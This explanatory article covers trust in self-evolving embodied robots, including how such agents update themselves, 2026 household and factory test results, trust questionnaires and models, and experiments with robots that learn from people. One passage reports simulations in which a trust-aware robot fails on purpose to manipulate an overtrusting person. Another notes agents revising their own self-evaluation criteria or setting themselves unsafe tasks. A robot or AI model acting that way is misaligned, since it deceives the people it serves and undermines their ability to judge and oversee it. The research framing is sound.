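# Trust and adaptability in self-evolving embodied agents

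## What is a self-evolving embodied agent, and what does it mean to trust one?

A self-evolving embodied agent is a real or simulated robot that keeps changing parts of itself after it is deployed. It uses its own experience to make these changes, which may affect its memory, skills, goals, the neural network that controls it, or even its body. "Embodied" means that the agent senses its surroundings and acts in them, unlike chatbots and other software that handles only text or images. What the agent senses next depends on what it has just done.

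For example, a family rents a home-care robot for an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. In the first week, it opens three cupboards to find a cup. By the fifth week, it goes straight to the right cupboard, brings her tea before her eight o'clock tablets, and comes round the table on her left because she hears better on that side. No engineer programmed any of this. By then she has also stopped watching the robot, and she turns her back while it carries boiling water because it has carried the kettle the same way every morning. One night the robot adopts a quicker way of carrying the kettle, which it worked out from its own attempts. The next morning she turns her back as usual, although she has never seen it carry the kettle this way.

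She depends on the robot because she can predict what it will do, but it stays useful only if it changes as her eyesight gets worse, her family moves the furniture, and a motor in its gripper wears. A robot that never changed would be easy to judge but would meet her needs a little less well each month. Each change means that some of what she has seen the robot do no longer helps her predict it. Whether she trusts the robot doesn't settle whether it deserves her trust.

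### What can change

In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) of Tsinghua University offer what they describe as the first systematic formalization of the idea. They define a self-evolving embodied agent by six things it can change: its memory, its tasks, its model of the world, its model of its own body, its network design, and its hardware. All six have to influence one another, so that the agent keeps adjusting as its body and surroundings change.

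They distinguish self-evolution from adaptation. An adaptive system changes its behavior after deployment, but the system that produces the behavior stays as its designers left it, except for its parameter values. A self-evolving system changes that underlying system. For example, an adaptive care robot might learn to grip slippery new cups more firmly, while a self-evolving one might reorganize how it stores its knowledge of the kitchen or take on a job nobody gave it.

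The distinction is less clear than it looks. A network's skills are stored in its parameters, so an agent that changes only those can still behave quite differently afterwards. It makes no difference to the woman in the kitchen which kind of change the agent made. For questions of trust, a wider definition of "update" works better, one that covers every lasting change an agent makes to itself from its own experience.

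The table lists the six components. The descriptions of when each one changes and the judgments of maturity come from Feng and colleagues, while the household examples are illustrations.

| What changes | Occasion for a change | In the care robot | How far the technology has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stored experience is outdated or misleading | It drops the cups' old location after the family rearranges the kitchen | Fairly feasible; conflicting memories and privacy remain problems |
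| Tasks | Current goals are infeasible or no longer fit | It adds "check that she drank the tea" to the job of making it | Harder; goals can drift, and the agent can set itself unsafe tasks |
| Model of the world | Observations contradict predictions | It comes to expect a blocked hallway on cleaning days | Fairly feasible; predictions far ahead lose consistency |
| Model of its own body | The body does not respond as expected | It allows for a weakened gripper motor | Works in part; lessons from simulation carry over imperfectly |
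| Network design | Performance keeps falling, or self-assessment no longer matches results | It adds a module for soft objects such as towels | Least mature; few guarantees of stability or safety |
| Hardware | Software changes cannot close the gap | It swaps one gripper for another | Rearranging and swapping parts works; wholly new kinds of body are largely unrealized |

In the network design row, Feng and colleagues include the criteria by which the agent evaluates itself. An agent that revises those criteria could measure steady improvement by a standard that nobody in the house shares. In the hardware row, one robot from their review, M4, already uses the same appendages as wheels, legs, hands or thrusters, depending on the task.

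The coupling matters as much as the list. Suppose the gripper motor weakens. On the account that Feng and colleagues give, the mismatch between the expected and the actual body first leads the agent to revise its predictions of how body and surroundings interact. It then favors memories that suit the weaker hand, rules out tasks that the hand can no longer manage, and may go on to alter the network. One worn part has set off four changes. All that the woman sees is that the robot no longer lifts the full kettle, and she has no way to tell a sensible precaution from a fault. (Their scheme does put a check in front of every change, in which a verifier applies limits on risk and cost.)

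Feng and colleagues say that no existing system achieves the full loop across software and hardware, and they present their proposal as a vision for the field. Their worked example, a home robot that makes a cup of tea while it updates its memory of the user's preferences and past failures, is a thought experiment. Many existing self-evolving agents are built on large language models and rewrite their prompts, memories or tools, while their perception and bodies stay fixed. Studies of service robots still rely on set tasks and short-term memory. Evidence about how people interact with robots that learn therefore comes from machines that change one or two parts of themselves, and it may not apply to a machine that changes all six.

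### Policies, weights and memories

An agent's policy is the part that turns what it senses into actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the policy in Helix 02, the model that the Californian company released in January 2026 to control its humanoid robots. The policy takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, signals from touch sensors in the fingertips, and measurements of the robot's posture. It outputs commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

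Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot movements. *Helix* describes an earlier version of Figure's model, which has two parts that run at different speeds. The slow part handles high-level goals, and the fast part translates the slow part's output into movement 200 times a second. If the robot is told to "bring her the tea," the slow part handles that goal while the fast part steadies the cup if it begins to tilt.

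A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the very many numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers slightly, again and again, until the outputs improve. Nobody can identify a habit by looking at a single weight, and one round of training changes a great many weights together. Training the robot to handle towels may therefore also change how it handles cups, and may even make it lose an older skill.

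An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping an experience memory, a store of lessons from past tasks that it retrieves when a similar task comes up. ExpeL, one of the systems that Feng and colleagues review, extracts general rules from the records of earlier attempts and uses them to guide later ones. If the lessons are in plain language, a person can read, correct or delete them, which makes this kind of update much easier to inspect than a change of weights. The update can still be harmful, because a stored note that the robot need not ask the woman before clearing the table changes its conduct just as surely as retraining would.

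### How reliable robots are in late 2026

Homes are hard for robots to work in because no two are alike. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced a VLA for household work, ranks doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, above agility and dexterity.

Figure tested its newest model, Helix 2.5, on this problem in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced, and had its robot tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in them without any new training. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A network with the same task training, but without Helix 2.5's pretraining on recordings of human activity, succeeded in 9% of trials. Fox (2026), in *A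 new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports 8% for that network.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), describes Figure's strict scoring rules. A living room counted as tidy only if every one of 13 to 15 toys was put away, an incomplete chore earned no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. According to the same report, Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were unfamiliar.

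A 56% success rate is remarkable for a robot that is new to a home, but poor for a household that wants its beds made. If the three chores were equally hard and their outcomes independent, a family that asked for all three each evening would get them all done on fewer than one evening in five. The writer at 爱范儿 thought that ten or twelve chores at 80 to 90% would make limited trials in homes more attractive, and pointed out that rented houses lack much of the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet. According to the same article, a rival company, 1X, has taken household orders for its Neo robot since February 2026, at $20,000 each. It hands almost any slightly complicated action, such as fetching water from the fridge, to a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset, so a customer who trusts Neo with such a job is largely trusting the operator.

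Results from factories are much higher. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and Parada (2026) introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. Another model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The project was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long each took. The 96% could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the larger sample would give a plant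 manager much more reason to trust the figure.

Neither result measures how a robot performs after it has begun to change itself. In the Helix 2.5 test, Figure used one fixed version of the network for each chore and adjusted nothing to suit a particular home, so the 56% applies only to those versions. If the same robot practiced for a month in one flat, it might do far better there, which is the reason to let it learn. But the 56% would no longer describe it, and nobody would have run another 420 trials on the changed robot.

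### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers who study people and robots have not agreed on what trust is. In *The dynamic nature of trust*, Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) note that the literature uses reliability, faith, confidence and belief as substitutes for trust, and that disciplines analyze it differently. A useful starting point is a definition from organizational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguished this willingness from the qualities that earn it and from the risks people take because of it.

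Applied to robots, this separates trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is how fit the robot is for that role, regardless of what anyone believes. Reliance is what people do, whether they let the robot act, check its work or take over. The woman's daughter may distrust the robot but still leave her mother alone with it because no human carer is free. A nurse may trust it completely but still check every tablet because the rules require it. Inferring trust from use alone would therefore misjudge both people.

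Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three qualities by which people judge whether someone deserves trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is easy to apply to a robot, which either can or can't carry a full kettle across the room without spilling. Benevolence, the wish to do good to the person who trusts, is harder to apply, since few people would credit a care robot with goodwill. But one can ask whether its goals, and those of the company behind it, serve the interests of the person it cares for. Integrity, which for them meant holding to principles that the trusting person accepts, becomes a matter of whether the robot keeps to its stated limits even when a shortcut would finish the job sooner. An update may affect any one of these qualities without changing the others. More practice with the kettle affects the robot's ability. If the robot starts to choose its own tasks, a long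 record of carrying the kettle without spilling doesn't show whose interests those tasks serve.

Lee and See (2004) applied this line of thought to automation, using "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Calibrated trust need not be high. For example, someone who lets the robot fold towels but keeps it away from the stove may have well-calibrated trust.

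Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot's performance warrants, and it leads to misuse. Rhim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a robot's unsafe instructions in a potentially dangerous situation. The opposite error, undertrust, leads to disuse. The woman undertrusts the robot if she saw it drop a cup in its first week and still keeps it away from the china long after it has learned to hold a cup properly. Rhim and colleagues judge that disuse tends to do less direct harm than misuse, though people then miss the robot's benefits. Those benefits may be considerable for someone who cannot easily carry her own tea.

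Calibration also depends on how closely a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do, which Lee and See called temporal specificity. This matters far more for a machine that revises itself overnight than for a dishwasher. Such revision also conflicts with the way trust usually grows. Rhim and colleagues borrow a model of that growth from research on trust between people. At first, people look for assurance that the other party will do as they expect. Later they draw on what they have learned about its ability over repeated encounters, and later still on a sense that its values or interests match their own. The middle stage depends on past encounters being a guide to how the robot behaves now. After an update that she has not noticed, the woman's trust still fits the earlier version. If the new way of carrying the kettle is worse, she now overtrusts the robot.

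## How is trust in a robot measured?

Showing that the woman overtrusts her robot after an update requires measuring both how much she trusts it and how often it now succeeds. Successes are fairly easy to count, but trust is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it from what people say about a robot, what they do around it, and bodily signals such as gaze and heart rate. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found 30 measures in use, not all of which capture the same thing.

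### Questionnaires

Muir, who studied how operators trust automated machinery, wrote questions that robot researchers still use. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used four of them. People rate from 1 to 7 how well they can predict the robot from moment to moment, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The average is their trust score. A five-question version in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) includes an item on whether the robot responds similarly to similar circumstances at different times. A robot that learns may score lower on this item even when it improves, because an honest user should rate it as less consistent if it finds a safer way to carry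 a kettle.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) presents the most frequently cited questionnaire, a twelve-item checklist developed for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A journal version followed in 2000. Five items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive," and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable." Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and combine all twelve into one score, which treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that trust and distrust may be separate. If so, someone confident in the robot's grip but wary of its purposes would get a middling score that describes neither attitude.

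The checklist has other weaknesses. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it skews toward positive ratings. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, expert reviewers point out that the checklist's developers never reported how they turned a list of words into statements. One of the positive items is "I am familiar with the system." The woman could sincerely rate that item 7 the morning after an update had made it untrue.

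Madsen and Gregor designed their Human-Computer Trust scale for software that helps people make decisions. As Kohn and colleagues describe it, the scale has five items on each of five topics: how understandable, competent and reliable the system seems, how attached the person feels to it, and how much faith they have in it. Researchers often average all 25 items. For a home robot, that average could hide low scores on competence if the person is fond of the robot.

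In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), people rate how well single words and short phrases describe a robot. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) explains how the measure was developed. Ullman had 92 people sort 41 terms, including "kind" and "looks out for others," into groups of their own choosing. The results supported five dimensions of trust: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. People who think a term such as "ethical" can't apply to a machine can tick "Does Not Fit" instead of rating it.

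Ratings on the five dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and analyses usually find only two underlying factors, performance and morality. But in one study, learning about an agent's kindness changed people's benevolence ratings more than their other ratings. This matters for a robot that can revise its own goals, since its goals might change while its competence stays the same. The main doubt about the scale is that it may not work reliably when people meet a real robot, because researchers validated it with written descriptions (*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, 2024).

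The result of a trust experiment can depend on which scale the researchers use. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel had 30 students solve visual puzzles beside a robot that looked like a desk lamp. For one group the robot answered all 12 puzzles correctly, for another it got eight wrong, and for a third it gave no answers. Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the inaccurate robot. But only one of the 30 students said they would trust it to be there for them when needed. A researcher who measured only this emotional trust would have concluded that competence makes no difference. The groups were small, though, and people tend not to feel much emotional trust in a robot that looks like a desk lamp, however competent it is.

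Many researchers write their own questions instead of using a validated questionnaire. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found custom questions in 26.5% of studies and validated questionnaires in 20.6%. Two studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured quite different things.

### Behavior

Watching what people do avoids some of these problems. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes four approaches: counting how often a person takes over from the robot, seeing whether the person gives it the next job, checking whether the person follows its advice, and looking for other changes in how the person acts around it. Kohn and colleagues add verification, or double-checking the robot's work, which they treat as a sign of distrust. In the kitchen, the woman's daughter could count how often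 her mother turns round to look at the kettle.

However, behavior has causes other than trust. People may leave a robot alone because they are busy, or check it because they are bored. They also rely on themselves more when the stakes are high.

Overtrust is especially hard to detect from records of when people check on a robot or take over from it. Someone who trusts a robot too much may never do either, and their record then looks the same as that of someone who has good reason to leave a reliable robot alone. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often the robot fails.

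People's answers to trust questionnaires sometimes match their behavior well, but not always. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. It also cites a chatbot experiment whose researchers named this mismatch the "trust reliance paradox." Risk may explain some of the mismatch. According to Rezaei Khavas, people report more trust in a robot when nothing is at stake than they show when they have something to lose.

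### Bodily signals

Sensors can monitor a person continuously without interrupting the task. Gaze is the best established of the signals they record. People who trust a machine less look at it more often. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for tasks where the person can watch the machine work, but advise against using sweating or heart-rate variability as the main measure. Both respond to stress and effort, whatever the cause.

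In an experiment in *PPTP* (2025), a program used muscle activity, skin conductance and heart signals to estimate people's trust in a robot partner, as measured by Muir's questions. It was right 78.5% of the time, and 81.1% when it also used data on how well the person and robot performed together. The performance data alone gave 73.1%, so the sensors added eight percentage points. Trust and mental load both rose with the difficulty of the task, so the program may have been detecting effort as much as trust.

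### Why one rating is not enough

Most studies measure trust once, at the end of a session. If a woman rates her trust in a robot at 5 out of 7 after a month, she may have started at 2 and warmed to it, or started at 7 and lost confidence after it spilled her tea. Her next rating is likely to depend on which happened. A single late rating also relies on her memory of the whole month.

Frequent ratings are a nuisance, so researchers shorten them. Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-item MDMT for repeated use, and in one method that Kohn and colleagues describe, people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Most studies with repeated ratings still cover a single session, but Ayub and colleagues studied people and a learning robot over five.

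### Models of trust over time

Repeated ratings let researchers write an equation for how trust changes. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one by Lee and Moray. People ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. Lee and Moray's equation predicts trust from its previous level and from the plant's recent performance and faults.

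Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to a robot that clears a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. In their online experiment, which had usable data from 222 people, participants watched a video of the robot reaching for each object and chose whether to step in or let it continue. The human-robot team gained 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely and lost 9 if the robot dropped it. Moving a bottle safely earned 1 point, dropping one carried no penalty, and stepping in always scored 0. Participants answered Muir's questions before the task and after every object.

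The researchers then fitted what they call a linear Gaussian model:

next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* + random noise

The values of *a* and *b* depend on what has just happened, so they are different after a dropped can than after a safely moved bottle. "Linear" refers to the straight-line rule and "Gaussian" to the bell-shaped spread of the noise. The model also treats each questionnaire score as an imperfect reading of the person's trust.

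Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 after a failure. A person's trust would then fall from 6 to 3.5, a loss of 2.5 points, or from 3 to 2, a loss of 1. Chen and colleagues also found that failure lowered high trust more than low trust, while success raised low trust more than high trust. The ends of the scale probably account for some of this, since trust cannot fall below 1 or rise above 7.

People who trusted the robot more also stepped in less often, especially when it reached for the glass. But a model of their choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), and it had more adjustable parameters.

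A further experiment gives better evidence that trust is worth modeling. One version of the robot used the trust model and moved the bottles first and the glass last, while the other ignored trust and began with the glass. People intervened on the glass 31% less often with the first version in an online test with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a test with 20 participants and a real robot. Yet average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Interventions seem to have depended on how much people trusted the robot when it reached for the glass, which an average over the whole task does not show.

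A robot that can estimate trust can also manipulate it. In simulations, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot did so with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This strategy scored better than maximizing trust.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep two running totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds another fixed weight to β. The starting totals represent what the person expects before seeing the robot do anything. Together the totals define a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that grows narrower as evidence accumulates. Its mean is the predicted trust:

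predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The next example uses made-up weights. Both totals start at 2, a success counts as 1 and a failure counts as 3.

| What the woman sees | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

One spilled kettle has cost the robot fifteen good mornings.

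Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were right in 70% to 90% of cases, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received the first ten ratings and then every tenth one. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, OPTIMo. The comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo, which normally also learns from people's interventions but could not do so here.

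Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. Guo and Yang call some of the exceptions "oscillators," because their trust swung widely, and others "disbelievers," because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

In both models, for a given amount of experience, a failure lowers trust more in a trusting person than in a wary one. In the Beta model, a failure also has less effect after long experience. In the Beta example, a failure after 80 successes lowers trust only from 0.98 to 0.94, because the totals are already large. In Chen and colleagues' model, the effect depends only on the current level of trust, not on how many successes came before. Most of Guo and Yang's participants did become steadier in their trust as the trials went on, which favors the Beta model. Chen and colleagues' participants saw the robot handle only five objects, too few to show whether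 long experience reduces the effect of a failure.

### Measuring calibration

None of these scores alone shows whether trust is calibrated. Researchers need to compare trust with the robot's success on the same task, preferably in the same units. A 6 out of 7 on Muir's scale does not translate into a success rate. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI makes the comparison easier. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that it asks people to estimate percentages, such as how much of the time the robot was reliable. The figures below are invented to show the method.

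| Task | Success rate she expects | Actual successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 60% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 points too low |
| Fetching a cup | 85% | 17 of 20 (85%) | None |
| Carrying the kettle | 95% | 13 of 20 (65%) | 30 points too high |
| All three | 80% | 48 of 60 (80%) | None |

Averaged across tasks, her trust looks perfectly calibrated, but she undertrusts the robot with towels and overtrusts it with boiling water. Repeating the comparison over time would show whether her trust follows changes in the robot. Kohn and colleagues describe a related measure, the "area under the trust curve," which adds up frequent trust ratings over a session and compares them with the machine's reliability. The separate rows are worth keeping because averaging across tasks or over time can hide errors that cancel out.

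In the Beta model, trust does not always become better calibrated with experience. If a robot succeeds nine times in ten and each failure counts three times as much as a success, predicted trust settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Read as an expected success rate, that is 15 points too low, and further experience will not correct it.

Both models also assume that the robot's ability stays the same, as their developers acknowledge. With the example weights, predicted trust would be 0.83 after the robot succeeded in 38 of its first 40 tasks. If an update then cut its true success rate to 50% and it failed five of the next ten tasks, predicted trust would fall only to 0.66, because the old successes still count in full. The robot's overall success rate would also be misleading, at 86% (43 of 50 tasks). Comparing 0.66 with 86% would suggest that the woman undertrusts the robot, when she actually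 overtrusts it because its true success rate is now 50%.

Counting successes afresh after each update would correct the robot's side of the comparison but would leave a small sample. On the human side, Chen and colleagues suggest tracking the robot's ability as a separate quantity that can change. A simpler remedy is to shrink the old totals when an update arrives. In this example, halving both totals leaves trust at 0.83 at first, but it falls to 0.57 after the same ten tasks. This describes the woman's trust better only if she knows about the update and discounts what she saw before it.

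## What happens to trust when people watch a robot learn?

Besides changing through overnight updates, a robot may do much of its learning in front of people, who correct it, show it what to do and see whether it gets the next attempt right. In experiments, people's trust in the robot has risen in some cases and fallen in others. Trust has mostly followed the success that people saw, and learning alone has added little to it.

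### A robot that forgets what people taught it

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had 60 students teach a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and a single arm, over five sessions each. In each session, a student taught the robot five new household objects by typing each object's name into a tablet and saving pictures of it from several angles. The student then put a few objects on the table and asked for one by name, and the robot pointed to its choice. Students could also test it on objects from earlier sessions. The last session came an average of 25 days after the first, and by the end of it each student had taught the robot 25 objects.

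The researchers compared three ways of learning, with 20 students for each. In finetuning, the robot retrains its network on pictures from the current session only, and so loses much of what it learned before. Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL) doesn't retrain the network. It reduces the pictures of each new object to a few typical points, called centroids, and identifies an object by finding the closest centroids. Learning a new object adds centroids without changing the old ones. Joint training keeps every picture and retrains on all of them each time. That should prevent forgetting, but by the fifth session it took 20 to 30 seconds, compared with less than one second for CBCL.

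After every session, the students rated their trust from 1 to 5 on six items from Madsen and Gregor's scale. The table shows the average ratings. The percentages are approximate and show how often the robot found the right object.

| Session | Finetuning | CBCL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 (50%) | 3.07 (50%) | 2.85 (60%) |
| 2 | 1.92 (30%) | 3.09 (50%) | 2.99 (60%) |
| 3 | 1.66 (25%) | 2.76 (50%) | 2.49 (45%) |
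| 4 | 1.75 (25%) | 2.64 (50%) | 2.41 (45%) |
| 5 | 1.51 (25%) | 2.74 (50%) | 2.61 (45%) |

Trust in the finetuning robot fell by one point. More than half of that drop came between the first and second sessions, when the robot could first forget something it had learned earlier. Trust was significantly lower in every later session than in the first. In the CBCL group, it was significantly lower than in the first session only in session 4, and in the joint training group, it did not differ significantly between any two sessions.

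Trust may not have held steady in those two groups, since it fell by about 0.4 points in both between sessions 1 and 4. The drop was statistically significant for CBCL but not for joint training, where the students' ratings varied more. With only 20 people per group, a test can easily miss a change of that size.

The finetuning group also trusted its robot less from the start, although that robot performed about as well as the CBCL robot in session 1. The 1.23-point gap between the two groups in session 5 therefore overstates the effect of forgetting. The fall in trust within the finetuning group is better evidence of that effect.

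Students also came to see the forgetful robot as less competent (from 4.72 to 3.27 out of 7) and less usable (from 73 to 59 out of 100). They did not find it significantly colder or more uncomfortable to be around, and teaching it felt like no more work than before. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, forgetting lowered their view of the robot's ability but seems not to have affected the other factors in trustworthiness.

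People had little trust even in the robots that remembered. Averaged over all sessions, both groups rated them below the midpoint of the scale, which is unsurprising given that about half of all requests failed. The same methods had scored above 90% on standard picture collections or when researchers did the teaching. Ayub and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the students taught, and note that the students saved only four or five pictures of each object. Expertise might not have helped. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023), which covers 200 sessions with 40 people, reports that experts and non-experts taught a Fetch robot in different ways, but that this had no effect on its performance.

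Robot vision has improved since then. Figure's Helix 2.5 tidied away toys in unfamiliar homes without first being taught what the toys looked like. If the experiment were repeated today, all three groups would probably trust the robot more. The drop in trust after the robot forgot is more likely to reappear, because it happened when the robot lost something the students had taught it, and a robot with better vision can still lose a skill.

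Students also chose their own tests. In later sessions, many in the finetuning group tried more new objects than old ones, which made their robot look better than it was. People at home will do much the same. If the woman in the kitchen asks only for the cup she uses now, she may keep trusting a robot that can no longer find her reading glasses.

### Robots that visibly improve

Chi and Malle got a more encouraging result in *People dynamically update trust when interactively teaching robots* (2023). They had 220 people teach a simulated robot over 15 trials, and trust grew as the robot made progress. However, only those who had taught a fast learner became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks.

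Judging a robot by how quickly it learns seems reasonable. Someone who has watched a robot learn to greet visitors after two corrections has more reason to expect it to pick up the next job quickly than someone whose robot needed twelve. But a fast learner also makes fewer mistakes along the way, so its teacher sees more successes. People may have responded to the number of successes rather than the speed of learning.

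Trust can also affect how people teach a robot. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) describe people teaching mainly by telling the robot what to do or by judging what it had done. They chose between these methods based on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. A teacher who misjudges the robot could therefore choose the wrong method.

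People also expect more of a robot as it progresses. In an experiment with trainee robots, errors late in training reduced trust more than early ones did. This fits Chen and colleagues' model, in which a failure does the most damage when trust is high. It fits less well with Guo and Yang's model, in which a long record reduces the effect of each new failure. If the finding holds for home robots, spilling a cup would damage trust more in the fifth week than in the first.

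### Teachers and bystanders

*Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2023) compared ways for a home robot to learn with different amounts of help from the person it lives with. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, needs hardly any help. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person's feedback guides the trials. A person demonstrates the task in the method that needs the most help.

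Greater involvement made the robot seem less humanlike, but trust depended on how successful people thought the robot was, not on the level of involvement. Care partners, who support someone at home, rated the robot as less successful at a task involving medicine than the general population did. They may have better understood the harm a mistake with medicine can do.

Tarakli (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral thesis on robots that people can teach. Deeper involvement made people more invested in the robot, but whether they viewed it favorably depended strongly on how transparent it was and how it behaved.

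In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it while it learned how to behave properly in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from many mistakes to almost none. The teachers lost less trust over the early mistakes than the supervisors did, and they came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. This held even when the robot learned slowly.

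Teachers also gave themselves more of the credit for the robot's improvement. But Chi and Malle controlled how the robot performed, so the teachers' extra trust did not come from having trained a better robot. The extra trust may have done no harm here, because the robot ended up nearly flawless. If it had stopped improving halfway, teachers who felt they had taught it well could have trusted it too much.

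These results need not conflict with those of Moorman and colleagues. Helping to teach a robot may make people more forgiving of its early mistakes, while later trust depends mainly on how well it performs. The students in the Fetch experiment all taught the robot, but they still trusted the forgetful robot less, so people seem to lose patience if the mistakes continue.

People can also believe they are teaching a robot when it is learning nothing. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and compared how often each robot updated itself with how often it appeared to. Some robots never updated and only followed scripts or moved their gaze in response to the person, yet people still exaggerated their own movements and adjusted their timing as though the robot were learning. The sample is small and unsystematic,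 but it suggests that a responsive manner alone can convince people that their corrections have had an effect. The woman might tell her robot to keep the kettle level, see its head turn toward her, and assume she has fixed the problem.

People can also make the opposite mistake. A robot that updates constantly may appear to learn only when the change is large enough to see. By then its behavior may be the result of dozens of small updates that nobody noticed.

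### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that only one set of robots improved. Chi and Malle designed their robot to get better, whereas the Fetch robot's success rate stayed at about 50% throughout with CBCL and fell with finetuning. Guo and Yang's model shows why a constant success rate may build so little trust. When failures count three times as much as successes, predicted trust in a robot that is right half the time settles at only 0.25 out of 1, however long it works. If the robot makes fewer mistakes each day, that level keeps rising.

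The CBCL robot's knowledge did grow. At 50%, it knew two or three of five objects in the first session. If that rate held for everything it had learned, it knew about twelve of 25 by the last session, yet trust in it was slightly lower. Ayub and colleagues had predicted that trust would fall whichever method the robot used, and they note that its growing knowledge did not build trust the way a robot's learning had in Chi and Malle's 2023 experiment. People apparently judged the robot by how often it failed, which is a sensible test for most household purposes.

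Moorman and colleagues found that people viewed a robot more favorably when it was physically present, so the Fetch robot's low ratings are unlikely to come from its having a body. A more important difference between simulated and real robots is that a simulated robot can be programmed to improve at set times. Ayub and colleagues point out that the simulated robot in Chi and Malle's 2023 experiment followed pre-programmed behavior and did not learn from what people told it. Such experiments can show how people respond to a robot's progress, but not how often a real robot will improve.

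People learn about a robot while it learns about them, so growing familiarity may also affect their trust. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reports something similar among blind people who used a navigation robot repeatedly. Some grew more confident as they got to know how it moved and described things, though others' confidence stayed level or dipped in the third week.

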